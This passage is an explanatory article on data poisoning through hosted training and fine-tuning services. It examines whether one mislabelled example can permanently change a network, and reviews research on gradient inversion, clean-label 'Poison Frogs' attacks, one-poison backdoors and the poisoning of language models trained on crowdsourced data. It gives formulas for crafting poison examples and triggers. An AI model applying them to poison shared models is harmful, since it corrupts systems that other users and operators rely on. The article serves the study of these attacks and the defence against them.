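# Data poisoning through a model training API: how far one mislabelled example can change a neural network

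## What a hosted training service lets a stranger change

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change what a machine-learning model does after training. It is part of adversarial machine learning, the study of how people deliberately make learning systems fail and how to prevent it. Data poisoning matters in practice because many services train on material from outsiders, such as spam reports, ratings and chat transcripts.

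Some companies also sell training through a training API, an interface that takes in examples and passes them to a hosted service. Customers can use it to produce a working model without owning any of the machines. One claim about such services is that an outsider can permanently change what a neural network outputs by submitting a single mislabelled example. The claim is trivial if it includes tiny changes, since almost any training example shifts a network's outputs slightly. It would describe a serious weakness if it means that one well-chosen example can permanently reverse a decision that other people rely on.

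### What training does to a network

A labelled example is an input paired with the answer the model should give, such as a photograph with the word "bungalow", an email with the label "spam", or a question with a good reply. A mislabelled example pairs the input with a wrong answer. The network turns an input into an output using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how strongly each unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the labels.

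To adjust anything, the training program needs a score for how bad the current output is. That score is the loss. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the label. If the network puts 90% on the label, the loss is about 0.1; if it puts 10% there, the loss is about 2.3. The program then works out the gradient, which lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a short way in the opposite direction:

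$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla_w L(x_i, y_i)$$

Here $L(x_i, y_i)$ is the loss on input $x_i$ with label $y_i$, and $\nabla_w L$ is its gradient with respect to the weights $w$. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the weights move in one step. The batch size $B$ is the number of examples whose gradients the program averages before each update. An epoch is one full pass through the training data.

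With 5,000 examples in batches of 50, an epoch takes 100 steps. Over three epochs, each example takes part in 3 of the 300 steps, with a weight of one-fiftieth in the batch's average gradient each time. Gradients vary in size, so these figures alone don't show that one bad example has little effect, as people commonly assume. The relevant measure is the example's influence, which is the change in the model's output on a given input that comes from including that example in training.

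A submitted example may also never be used for training, because services hold back part of the data to check the result. Google Cloud's *AutoML beginner's guide* gives the default split for images as 80% for training, 10% for validation (choosing the training settings) and 10% for a final test. If the service splits the data at random, a single poison example has a one-in-five chance of being left out of the training set.

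### The services on offer in late 2026

Automated classifier training is the form of hosted training closest to the textbook picture. The customer uploads labelled images or a table, and the service picks the architecture and settings and trains the classifier. Google's version is AutoML, which Google Cloud's *Train and use your own models* listed in June 2026 for image classification, object detection and tabular data. Amazon's SageMaker Canvas also trains on tables and images, according to AWS's *Custom models*. This market is shrinking, though. Google Cloud shut down the text and video versions of AutoML in the summer of 2025 and pointed their users to its Gemini language models. Microsoft also plans to retire its image service and will support existing customers until 25 September 2028, according to its page *What is Custom Vision?*

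Fine-tuning language models has replaced much of that. A provider takes a model already trained on vast amounts of text and continues training it on a customer's much smaller dataset. As of November 2026, Google Cloud offers supervised tuning of Gemini on hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces candidate replies and training favours the ones that score well. Customers can also tune a model that has already been tuned. A supervised job produces a new model that combines the original with the newly trained parameters, and leaves the Gemini that everyone else uses unchanged.

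OpenAI is ending its self-serve fine-tuning service. It closed the service to organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, then in July to customers who had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will accept no new jobs after 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models, including any that were taught something wrong, will keep working until OpenAI retires their base model. For GPT-4.1, that date is 14 January 2027.

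A third kind of service lets customers run individual training steps. Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, described in its May 2026 documentation as "a training API for researchers and developers", has one command that computes gradients and another that applies them to the weights. According to Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, both commands act on the caller's own fine-tuned model. The customer writes the loss function and the training loop. Tinker uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Customers may download the result.

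With that much control, a customer can easily show that one mislabelled example changes a network. Training on that example a thousand times at a high learning rate would certainly change the outputs, but nobody would call it an attack.

The remaining form doesn't look like a training service to the people who supply its data. A mail provider retrains its spam filter on the reports that users file, or a company updates a model based on how people react to its answers. *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a pipeline at Cursor, which makes a programming tool. The pipeline turned users' interactions with the company's coding model into training signal and produced a new checkpoint, or saved version of the weights, every five hours. The provider infers each label from what the user does, so the user never fills one in.

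### Who bears the damage

A customer who deliberately uploads a wrong example while tuning Gemini damages only his own copy, because the job makes a new model. He paid for that model, and he is the one who gets its wrong answers. He could put the tuned model behind a public chatbot, or download weights from Tinker and publish them, which would expose other people to the wrong answers. But those people would be trusting a malicious publisher, and someone who runs the whole training job has no reason to limit himself to one example.

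The claim therefore matters in practice in two situations, when many people use a shared model that trains on everyone's submissions, and when a third party gets an example into the dataset for an honest customer's private copy.

In the second situation, a stranger doesn't need to break in. Google's guide advises customers who lack data to collect it by hand or outsource the job. Firms have also long hired strangers to label data, although Amazon closed both its Mechanical Turk marketplace and its SageMaker Ground Truth labelling service to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. A hired labeller chooses the label but usually not the picture, whereas a visitor to a classifier built with Microsoft's image service can supply the picture but not the label. Microsoft's *Test and retrain a Custom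 Vision model* describes a page that collects the images people have submitted to a finished classifier and lists first those that could improve it most. The owner can move any of them into the training set but picks the tag by hand, so a visitor's picture becomes a mislabelled example only if the owner tags it wrongly.

Crowdsourced fine-tuning, in which a provider trains a language model on conversations gathered from the public, can let a stranger control both the input and the label of a training example. The open chatbot Vicuna, for instance, was trained on conversations that people shared through a site called ShareGPT. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, distinguish two ways of contributing. Under direct submission, a contributor sends finished pairs of instruction and response, and so writes both the input and the label. Under hosted interaction,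 the provider keeps people's chats with its own model, so the contributor writes only the prompts and the model writes the replies. Hosted interaction seems much safer against wrong labels, though less so if the provider also trains on ratings. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, report that one ordinary user can change a feedback-trained model for everyone using only prompts and votes.

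Furukawa and Oprea designed poison examples to extract other people's data. Their simulated attacker submits an ordinary question and answer, along with a second exchange in which the user asks for a question on some topic and the model replies with that same question. Training on such pairs makes the model more likely to reproduce questions that other contributors submitted. By default, they mixed 100 poison examples into 5,040 honest ones. With only 50, the share of honest contributors' questions that they could recover almost word for word from Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, rose from 2.38% to 8.84%.

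This is good evidence that a stranger's contributions can reach shared weights and hurt other contributors, but poor evidence for the claim about one mislabelled example. The experiment used fifty poison examples, which is few compared with five thousand but still more than one, and none had wrong answers in the ordinary sense. It also imitated a crowdsourced dataset on open models and did not test a live service.

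Bursztein (2018) describes attempts to poison Gmail's live spam filter in *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview based on Google's own defences against abuse. Some of the more advanced spammer groups reported huge quantities of spam as "not spam", hoping the filter would train on the reports and start to let such mail through. He counts at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but doesn't say that any of them worked. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so shifting one component would not necessarily have changed the final verdict.

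The spammers' reliance on volume is only weak evidence that single examples are ineffective. They had no obvious way to work out which single report would change the filter most, and sending more reports took almost no effort. They also wanted to get a whole stream of mail through, which is a different task from changing how the filter classifies one message.

### What counts as poisoning

Poisoning is an attack that changes a model's weights. Many well-known tricks against AI systems leave the weights unchanged. Bursztein describes a spammer who noticed that when the same attachment part appeared several times in an email, Gmail displayed only the last one. The spammer added an invisible first part filled with the names of reputable domains so that the message would pass as respectable. This was an adversarial input, meaning an input designed so that a finished model misjudges it, and it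 did not change the filter's weights.

Prompt injection works on language models in a comparable way. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and the model acts on them when it reads the text. The behaviour stops when the text is removed. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws the same boundary, excluding attacks that work purely through prompts or retrieved text because they change no parameters. The boundary is not quite strict in practice. If the provider later trains on its stored chats, a transcript containing an injected instruction can become a training example.

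Accidental label noise is harder to separate from poisoning, because it does change the weights. The imaginary customer in Google's guide has a few hundred photographs of houses that an intern labelled some months ago and nobody has checked since. Some of those labels are presumably wrong. One of the intern's mistakes could be identical to an attacker's poison example, but the intern's mistakes are more or less random, while an attacker looks for the combination of input and wrong label that has the largest effect. So even solid evidence that networks tolerate large amounts of random label noise doesn't settle what one chosen example can do.

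Attackers also have different goals, and the goal determines how plausible it is that a single example is enough. The most modest goal is to change the output on one target, a particular input such as one photograph or one sender's message, and leave all other outputs unchanged. The poison example then has to change the output only at the target, and can be very similar to it.

Li and colleagues define a backdoor as a conditional mapping in which the model gives the attacker's chosen output when the input meets a trigger condition and behaves normally otherwise. The trigger may be a single word, but researchers have also used long templates and whole topics. A backdoor is harder to achieve with one example because the altered behaviour must carry over to any input that contains the trigger, including inputs the attacker has never seen, and one example provides very little evidence that the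 trigger is the part that matters.

The third kind of attack is sabotage, which aims to lower a model's general accuracy. Accuracy is an average over many inputs, so one example would have to cause errors on a good share of them. The Gmail attacks fall between single-target attacks and sabotage, since the spammers wanted to move the boundary between spam and legitimate mail for a whole class of messages. Furukawa and Oprea's data theft fits none of the three kinds. What Li and colleagues call safety alignment drift doesn't quite fit either. In that case, further training makes a language model more likely to answer harmful requests, or to refuse harmless ones, without any trigger.

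### The claim in five premises

Li and colleagues classify attackers on fine-tuning by what they can access. Some can edit the weights directly, and some publish a tampered-with add-on for others to download. The stranger in the one-example claim can only slip data into someone's training set or upload it through an interface, and perhaps look at the outputs afterwards. The alarming form of the claim holds only if five things are true of him and the service.

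These conditions must all hold for the same model, which loose versions of the claim overlook. On a service like Tinker, a customer can easily produce a large and lasting effect, but only in a model that nobody else uses. With a spam filter on the scale of Gmail's, anybody can submit an example by pressing a button, but producing a large and lasting effect is difficult. A result from the first setting doesn't show that such an effect is possible in the second.

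1. The example is accepted into a model that matters. It has to end up in the part of the data that the service really trains on, with the wrong label still attached, and people other than the attacker have to depend on the result.

2. One example can have a large effect. Large means enough to change a decision on the target. A shift in the fourth decimal place of a probability won't do.

3. The attacker can find that example. It is not enough that a damaging input exists somewhere among all possible inputs. A person who cannot see the weights, and often cannot see the rest of the data either, has to be able to pick it out in advance.

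4. The effect lasts. A shared model keeps training on other people's examples, possibly with a new version every few hours, and sooner or later the provider replaces it altogether. "Permanently" is the strongest word in the claim.

5. Checks do not stop it. A provider can screen uploaded data before training begins, and can compare the new model with the old one before anybody gets to use it. The example has to get past whatever the provider does at both points.

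## How one wrong label changes a network's outputs

To find out what one example did to a model, train a second model without it and compare the two. Let $z$ be the example, $D$ the rest of the training data, and $f(x; w)$ the output of a model with weights $w$ on an input $x$. The influence of $z$ on $x$ is

$$I(z, x) = f(x; w_{D+z}) - f(x; w_{D})$$

where training with the example produces the weights $w_{D+z}$ and training without it produces $w_D$. If a spam filter rates a message 95% likely to be spam without the example and 40% likely with it, the influence is −0.55 and the message probably gets through. The same example may have no influence at all on the next message, so a figure for influence means little until somebody names the input.

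Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, use almost the same definition, but with the change in loss instead of the change in output. Removing an example from the dataset shifts the make-up of later batches, which changes the model for reasons unrelated to that example, so they keep the example and multiply its loss by zero.

Retraining measures influence but doesn't explain it. The explanation comes from a single training step.

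### One training step

Take a model with one output and let the loss be half the squared residual, where the residual $r$ is the model's prediction on an example minus its label. The service trains on a poison example with input $x_p$ and label $y_p$, and the attacker cares about the output on some other input $x$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the residual times the gradient of the output:

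$$\nabla_w L = r \, \nabla_w f(x_p; w), \qquad r = f(x_p; w) - y_p$$

Gradient descent moves the weights by $-\eta$ times that gradient. For a small move, the output on $x$ changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with the move (multiply matching entries, then add up). Putting the two together gives

$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta \; r \; \langle \nabla_w f(x; w), \nabla_w f(x_p; w) \rangle$$

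Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the corresponding formula for classifiers and shows that the part it leaves out typically shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so it hardly matters when the rate is small.

The operator of the service normally sets the learning rate $\eta$. The label affects the step only through the residual $r$. If the prediction already equals the label, $r$ is zero and the step leaves the network unchanged, however unusual the input is.

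The inner product of the two gradients is the neural tangent kernel of the two inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes it as a measure of how similarly two examples respond to a tiny change in the weights. When the kernel is large and positive, training on one input moves the output on the other in the same direction. When it is zero, the second output does not change, and when it is negative, the second output moves in the opposite direction. The kernel also grows with the length of the gradients, so an example can have a strong effect because it resembles the target or because its gradient is long.

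An outsider's influence depends on whether they choose the picture or the label. A hired labeller who cannot choose the picture controls only the residual. A visitor who supplies a picture that the owner later labels correctly controls the kernel, and can affect the residual only by choosing a picture that the model gets wrong.

Ren ran the experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a large learning rate to make the changes visible. After one training step on a correctly labelled "4", the network became more likely to classify a "9" as a "4", while its output on a "0" hardly changed. The effect depends on how similar the network's gradients are for the two inputs, which in this case matches how similar the digits look to a person. A correctly labelled example can therefore push the network towards the wrong answer on a similar input.

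For a linear model, the output's gradient is the input, so the kernel never changes and the formula is exact. A deep network's kernel depends on its current weights, so it changes during training. Ren found the first 30 epochs on MNIST rather messy. After that, the kernel's size still changed a good deal, but the ranking of which digits affected which stayed fairly stable. In theory, the kernel stays fixed in the limit of infinitely wide networks, and *Tensor Programs IIb* (2021) shows that the one-step formula then holds after any number of steps.

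No service trains an infinitely wide network, but many start from a pretrained one, which also slows changes in the kernel during training. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, tracked the kernel on 2,500 pairs of inputs and found that it changed slowly when the network was pretrained and much faster when it started from random weights. The formula is therefore a better guide to fine-tuning than to training from scratch, provided the learning rate is small and training stays stable.

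### A worked example

In a simple example, a linear model has two weights, currently $(1, 0)$, so its output is the first number of the input. The model predicts the label +1 when the output is positive and −1 when it is negative. The learning rate is 0.1. The attacker wants to change the output on the probe input $(1, 1)$, which is currently 1.

The service now takes one step on the input $(1, 2)$ with the wrong label −1. The model predicts 1, so the residual is 2 and the gradient of the loss is $2 \times (1, 2) = (2, 4)$. Subtracting a tenth of the gradient from the weights gives $(0.8, -0.4)$, and the probe score falls from 1 to 0.4. The formula gives the same change, $-0.1 \times 2 \times 3 = -0.6$, where 3 is the inner product of $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$. With the correct label +1, the residual would have been zero and the weights would not have changed.

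Tripling the input to $(3, 6)$ changes the outcome drastically.

| Training input | Label | Residual | New weights | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 (correct) | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 2) | −1 (wrong) | 2 | (0.8, −0.4) | 0.4 |
| (3, 6) | +1 (correct) | 2 | (0.4, −1.2) | −0.8 |
| (3, 6) | −1 (wrong) | 4 | (−0.2, −2.4) | −2.6 |

With the wrong label, the larger input moves the probe six times as far, because the kernel triples and the residual doubles. The size of an input can matter more than its label. Even with its correct label, the larger input flips the decision and does more damage than the smaller input does with a wrong label.

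The correctly labelled $(3, 6)$ does harm only because squared loss counts a prediction of 3 as an error when the label is 1, even though 3 is on the right side. Under cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss usually used for classifiers, the same example with its correct label would do no harm and would raise the probe's output by about 0.04. The wrong label would lower it by 0.86, compared with 0.22 for the smaller input, so a larger input still makes a wrong label more harmful.

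Cross-entropy also limits the label's effect. In Ren's derivation, the residual has one entry per class, which is the predicted probability minus 1 for the labelled class and minus 0 for the others. No entry can exceed 1 in size. Suppose a two-class network gives the right answer a probability of 90%. A correct label then leaves residuals of 0.1 in size, and a wrong label leaves residuals of 0.9 with the opposite signs. At 99%, the wrong label's residuals are 99 times as large as the correct label's. The contrast is therefore greatest when the model is nearly certain of the right answer, but since the wrong label's residuals are then already close to 1, any further effect has to come from the input.

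### Batches and repetition

If a batch of 100 contains $(1, 2)$ with its wrong label and the model already fits the other 99 examples perfectly, the probe falls by 0.006 instead of 0.6, because averaging divides the poison example's gradient by 100.

But the model trains on the example again in every epoch. A hundred epochs at 0.006 each would add up to the full 0.6. The actual total is about 0.47, because the residual shrinks slightly each time the model moves towards the wrong label. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) shows more generally that residuals decay exponentially with the number of steps when the kernel stays fixed and the learning rate is small enough. If the model trained on $(1, 2)$ alone, each step would halve the residual, and repeated steps would move the probe's output from 1 to −0.2, flipping the decision.

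These figures overstate the attacker's effect. As the weights move, the model stops fitting the 99 correctly labelled examples perfectly, so their residuals grow and their gradients begin to counteract the change. A short training job also offsets little of the dilution, because three epochs restore only three hundredths of the single-example effect.

Repeating the large input has a different effect. One undiluted step on $(3, 6)$ with the label −1 moves the model's prediction on that input from 3 to −15, far past the label. A second step moves it to 48. By then training is diverging, so the model learns nothing from the example, right or wrong, and an operator would notice the divergence.

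### How one value can move an average anywhere

Dividing by the batch size protects the model only if each example's contribution has a limit. For example, if 99 thermometers read 20 degrees, someone who controls the hundredth can raise the average to 50 by reporting 3,020. With more thermometers, they could still do this by reporting a larger number.

The same trick works on lists of numbers such as gradients, as Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved. They studied training spread over many machines, where each worker computes a gradient and a central server combines them. A Byzantine worker is one that may send anything at all. Let the server add up the workers' vectors $V_1, \dots, V_n$ with any fixed weights $\lambda_i$ that aren't zero. If the last worker wants the result to be $U$, it sends

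$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n} U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n} V_i$$

The other workers' contributions cancel, leaving only $U$, the update the bad worker chose. A single bad worker can therefore control every update and prevent the model from ever converging. This applies to ordinary averaging, where every weight $\lambda_i$ equals $1/n$.

The attacker in this proof knows what all the other workers sent, and he sends a gradient directly. A user of a training API lacks that knowledge and can send only an input and a label, from which the service computes the gradient. The theorem therefore applies to data poisoning only if an attacker can find an example that produces the gradient he wants.

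### Turning a gradient into an example

For linear regression, an attacker can always construct a labelled example that produces the gradient he wants. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) shows how. Let $\alpha$ be the model's weights and $g$ the wanted gradient. The attacker uses $g$ as the input and $\alpha^\top g - 1$ as the label. The model predicts $\alpha^\top g$, so the residual is 1, and the gradient, which is the residual times the input, is $g$. Working backwards from a gradient to an example in this way is called gradient inversion.

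Hoang then uses it to control where training ends instead of a single step. The attacker picks the weights he wants the service to end up with, adds up the honest examples' gradients at those weights, and submits one example whose gradient there is the negative of that sum. The total gradient at those weights is then zero, and because squared loss for a linear model is convex, they are the best fit to the combined data.

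For example, suppose the honest data are 50 copies of $(1, 1)$ and 50 of $(1, -1)$, all labelled 1. Weights of $(1, 0)$ fit them perfectly. The attacker wants weights of $(-1, 0)$, which output −1 on all 100 inputs. At those weights the honest gradients add up to $(-200, 0)$, so he needs an example with a gradient of $(200, 0)$ to cancel them. The input $(200, 0)$ with the label −201 has that gradient. Adding it makes $(-1, 0)$ the optimum, so more epochs on the same data will bring the model closer to those weights.

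The example is obviously absurd, and Hoang points out that bounding the inputs blocks gradient inversion. But in regression the label needs a bound too. The small input $(1, 0)$ with the label −201 produces the same gradient, because the residual is now large instead of the input. A model that predicts prices has open-ended labels like this, whereas a photo classifier's labels come from a fixed list.

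Hoang also states the lemma for logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, but there it cannot hold for every gradient. Let $s = \alpha^\top x$ be the score and $\sigma(s)$ the probability the model derives from it. An example's gradient is $(\sigma(s) - y)x$, with $y$ equal to 0 or 1, and its inner product with $\alpha$ is $(\sigma(s) - y)s$, which never drops below about −0.28. The poison example's gradient would need an inner product far below that to make a model that is confidently wrong about many honest examples the best fit. One enormous example can still leave the classifier wrong with probabilities barely past 50%, but it cannot make the classifier confidently wrong about many honest examples.

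In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022), Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues found a similar gap between regression and classification. They prove that in linear regression a single poison example can reproduce any attack on the model. For a linear classifier of MNIST digits, they needed 2,000 poison examples alongside 60,000 honest ones to make it read every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2, and so on.

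The effect of a poison example depends on both the size and the direction of its gradient. In a model with $D$ weights, an honest example's gradient is nearly at right angles to the direction that would improve the model most, because there are so many possible directions. An attacker who chooses the input can give the gradient exactly the direction they want. Hoang estimates that each such example can harm the model about $\sqrt{D}$ times as much as an honest one improves it, and that flipping labels alone is weaker than choosing the input by the same factor. For a model with a million weights, that factor is 1,000. The estimate assumes idealised data spread evenly in all directions, so it doesn't predict the effect on real photographs, but it does suggest that the wrong label in a poison example contributes less to the damage than the chosen input.

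His main theorem extends the attack to services that replace the plain average with a more robust one, such as an average that shortens gradients above a maximum length. Poisoners can still move a linear model to any weights they choose once the number of weights, $D$, reaches $169H^2/P^2$, where $H$ is the number of honest examples and $P$ the number of poison examples. With one poison example per hundred honest ones, that is about 1.7 million weights. The theorem doesn't cover a single poison example, because it also requires far more honest examples than weights, and both conditions cannot hold when $P = 1$.

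### Why deep networks resist inversion

In a linear model, the gradient has as many entries as the input and lies along the same line. This match does not hold in a deep network. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, but the networks that classify them commonly have far more weights, and the gradient has one entry per weight. An attacker who adjusts 3,072 numbers can therefore produce only a small part of all possible gradients, and the network's non-linear layers distort and narrow that range further. For most gradients the attacker wants, there may be no matching picture.

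At each training step, the attack computed a harmful gradient, then adjusted the pixels of the poison pictures so that their gradient matched it as closely as possible, keeping every pixel between 0 and 255. Similar methods already existed in privacy research, where an attacker tries to reconstruct a training picture from its gradient. Unlike the poisoner, that attacker knows an exact match exists, because a real picture produced the gradient.

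An attacker who could send gradients directly did more damage than one who had to submit pictures. When the service used plain averaging, all three kinds of harmful gradient tested reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of guessing, with only 1% of contributions poisoned. With pictures, only one of the three did serious damage at that level, and only under ordinary gradient descent, where three of four training runs diverged. Against Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each update, the poison pictures mostly slowed training. Even at 20% poison, the best validation accuracy fell only from 67.1% to between 61% and 63%. Requiring the poison pictures to stay close to real photographs weakened the attack further.

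These results show that data can sometimes sabotage a deep network as hostile gradients do, which had been in doubt. They don't show that one example is enough. The attacker knew the current weights and inserted newly computed pictures at every step, more than 500 of them in one of the runs that diverged. Bouaziz and colleagues call the set-up impractical for now. They also aimed to sabotage the network rather than change its output on one target.

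A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing a single mislabelled example. The researchers trained a small network on 1,000 points to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is high. They then added copies of a single point with its label flipped and trained the network for one more step. The most damaging points brought accuracy close to guessing when the copies made up 10% of the data, but at 0.5% one step wasn't enough to do this.

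### Duplicates, rare inputs and chance

Suppose the honest data already contain the attacker's chosen input, correctly labelled +1, and he submits it again labelled −1. The first training step strongly affects the output for that input, because the input's kernel with itself is as favourable as the attacker could want and the residual is about 2. However, the network can give only one output for both copies. With squared loss, a network flexible enough to fit everything else settles on the average label, which is 0 with one honest copy and 0.8 with nine. With cross-entropy, the probability of the wrong label settles at one half with one honest copy and one tenth with nine, so a single mislabelled duplicate cannot make the wrong label more likely than the correct one.

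A network can learn different labels for near-duplicate inputs. In an artificial three-class problem, Ren tracked the network's prediction for a training example that lay among another class's examples. The prediction first moved towards the neighbours' class, because their residuals were still large and their gradients combined. As the network learned the neighbours, their residuals shrank, and the example's own label then moved the prediction to the wrong class. How much a mislabelled example affects the prediction for its own input can therefore depend on when training stops.

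Measuring influence by removing one example at a time can also understate the effect of duplicates. If an attacker submits the same poison example twice, removing one copy may change almost nothing because the other remains. Each copy then has an influence near zero, even if the two together reversed the network's decision.

A wrong label on a rare input can have a lasting effect because no similar honest examples correct it. In the earlier linear model with weights $(1, 0)$, one step on the input $(0, 5)$, labelled −1, changes the weights to $(1, -0.5)$. If the second number is zero in all honest inputs, their predictions stay the same, so they produce no new residual to push the second weight back. But the prediction for the input $(1, 4)$ drops from 1 to −1. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves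 a general version for linear models. If the clean data don't vary at all along the direction of the poison example, the poisoned and clean models agree on every clean input, so an accuracy test on ordinary data would not detect the poisoning. However, the attacker can't use this method to change predictions on ordinary inputs, because the poison example affects only inputs that share its unusual feature.

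The definition is hardest to apply when an effect is smaller than the difference between two training runs on identical data. Training starts from random weights and uses batches in random order, so the same dataset gives a somewhat different model each time. Nguyen and colleagues measured how often a single example's influence exceeds this variation. They used training sets of only 150 MNIST digits and 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, where each example should matter more than in a large dataset. For each pair of training example and test image, they computed a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least as large as the one observed. With varying initial weights, the p-values averaged 0.33 on the digits and 0.69 on the photographs. When the initial weights were fixed and only the batch order varied, the averages were 0.025 and 0.49.

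For most pairs of photographs, the influence was indistinguishable from noise. A few pairs showed an effect that was consistent across runs. But the training examples were ordinary images with their ordinary labels, not ones an attacker had chosen for their effect.

Because training is random, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, define influence as a change in the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. They find examples that alter this distribution drastically without necessarily moving its average. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat a 60% chance of being a cat in every run. With the poison example, half the runs give 95% and the other half 25%. The average is still 60%, but the attacker now gets the wrong answer in half the runs. Since the service may train the model only once, the useful measure for the attacker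 is how much the example raises the probability that the network's decision on the target flips.

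## Evidence that one training example can be enough

Several times since 2012, researchers have changed a trained model's decisions with a single training example. Whether those results apply to a hosted service depends mainly on how much of the model the training could change and what the attacker knew beforehand.

### One digit against a support vector machine

The oldest of these experiments attacked a support vector machine, a standard classifier before deep networks became common. Training it means finding the boundary between two classes that leaves the widest gap on either side. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov trained one on 100 MNIST images of handwritten digits to tell two digits apart, such as 7 and 1.

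The poison example began as a copy of a 7, labelled as a 1. An algorithm then changed its pixels in small steps, each time making the change that would raise the error on 500 further digits fastest and then recomputing the classifier. In the reported runs, one such example raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

So one example can sabotage a model, at least when it is one of only 101 and the attacker knows the other 100. Biggio and colleagues concede that assuming such knowledge is generally unrealistic, and suggest that a real attacker could collect similar data instead. When they repeated the attack on randomly chosen samples, the results varied considerably, which they attributed to the small datasets.

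Each run began with an ordinary labelling mistake, an unaltered 7 labelled 1. That image did much less damage than the finished poison example. As the attack went on, the bottom of the 7 straightened and began to resemble a 1, so the label looked less wrong while the error rate rose. This fits Hoang's later estimate that the choice of input matters more than the wrong label.

### One correctly labelled photograph

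A deep network has far more weights than a support vector machine, but people with little data often train only a small fraction of them. In transfer learning, they take a network that someone else trained on a large dataset, freeze every layer except the last, and train that layer on their own classes. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues did this in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) with InceptionV3, a public image classifier, using 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish.

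Their attack relies on features, the numbers that the frozen layers compute from a picture and pass to the last layer. Let $h(x)$ be the features of a picture $x$. The attacker picks a target $t$, such as a photograph of a fish, and a base picture $b$, such as a photograph of a dog, and looks for the poison picture

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|h(x) - h(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

The second term keeps $p$ close to the dog photograph, with $\beta$ setting how close, so an honest labeller would correctly label it a dog. The first term brings its features close to those of the fish. Because the last layer receives only features, training it to classify $p$ as a dog makes it classify the fish as a dog too. In the one-step formula, the similar features make the kernel between poison and target almost as large as the target's kernel with itself. The residual is also large, because a clean model would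 classify $p$ as a fish.

Shafahi and colleagues ran the attack 1,099 times, with a different target and one poison picture each time, and it always worked. The network typically gave the target's wrong class a probability of 99.6%, while accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. The attacker knew the network and its weights but none of the training photographs, which is plausible when the frozen part of the network is a public download.

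Shafahi and colleagues warn that a perfect score is not generally possible in transfer learning. Their last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example, including one labelled differently from its neighbours. With more examples than weights, the layer might be unable to fit them all, and a lone poison picture would be an obvious one to misclassify. They got the same result after adding 900 photographs of cats, but the cats were a third class, which also added weights to the layer.

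A single poison picture failed when training could change every layer. The test used a small network that already classified CIFAR-10 pictures, with an aeroplane as the target and a frog as the base. Training adjusted the early layers until the poison frog's features lay among those of other frogs again, while the aeroplane's features stayed among those of other aeroplanes. The boundary in the last layer hardly moved, whereas in transfer learning it had turned by 23 degrees on average.

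When every layer of the network was trained, the attack needed about 50 poison pictures, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, to make a bird pass for a dog in about 60% of trials. A single example therefore has much more power when a provider trains only a final layer on top of a public network than when it retrains the whole network.

Shafahi and colleagues also mention a cruder attack that is closer to the claim about one mislabelled example. An attacker who controls the label can submit the target itself with the wrong label, and a network that overfits will output that label when given the target again. They call this a "straightforward one-shot attack" but did not test it, because they were studying attackers who cannot control labels.

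An attack with one mislabelled example works only if training goes on long enough for the network to learn the example and the data contain no correctly labelled copy of the target. The attacker must also have the exact target in advance, which is easy if it is his own portrait or an email he has already written, but harder if it is somebody else's.

### A proof that needs no training data

In all these attacks, the attacker knew either the training data or the network's weights. Peinemann and colleagues, who first posted their proof in August 2025 and revised it in 2026, assume an attacker who knows neither. This attacker knows only the number of training examples ($n$), the largest norm among them ($R$), the type of model, the training method and its settings, and a limit ($B$) on the size of the model's outputs.

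The attacker wants to plant a backdoor. He picks a random direction, submits one poison example $x_p$ of length $r$ in that direction, and labels it +1. Later, he triggers the backdoor by adding $B$ times the poison example to any input he wants the model to classify as +1.

The main theorem for classifiers covers a linear model with weights $f$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|f\|^2 + C \sum_i \max\left(0,\; 1 - y_i f^\top x_i\right)$$

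where every label $y_i$ is +1 or −1. The sum is the hinge loss, which support vector machines also use. An example stops affecting the weights once its score $f^\top x_i$ has the right sign and a size of at least 1. Until then it pulls the weights along its own input, with a strength set by $C$. The first term pulls the weights back towards zero.

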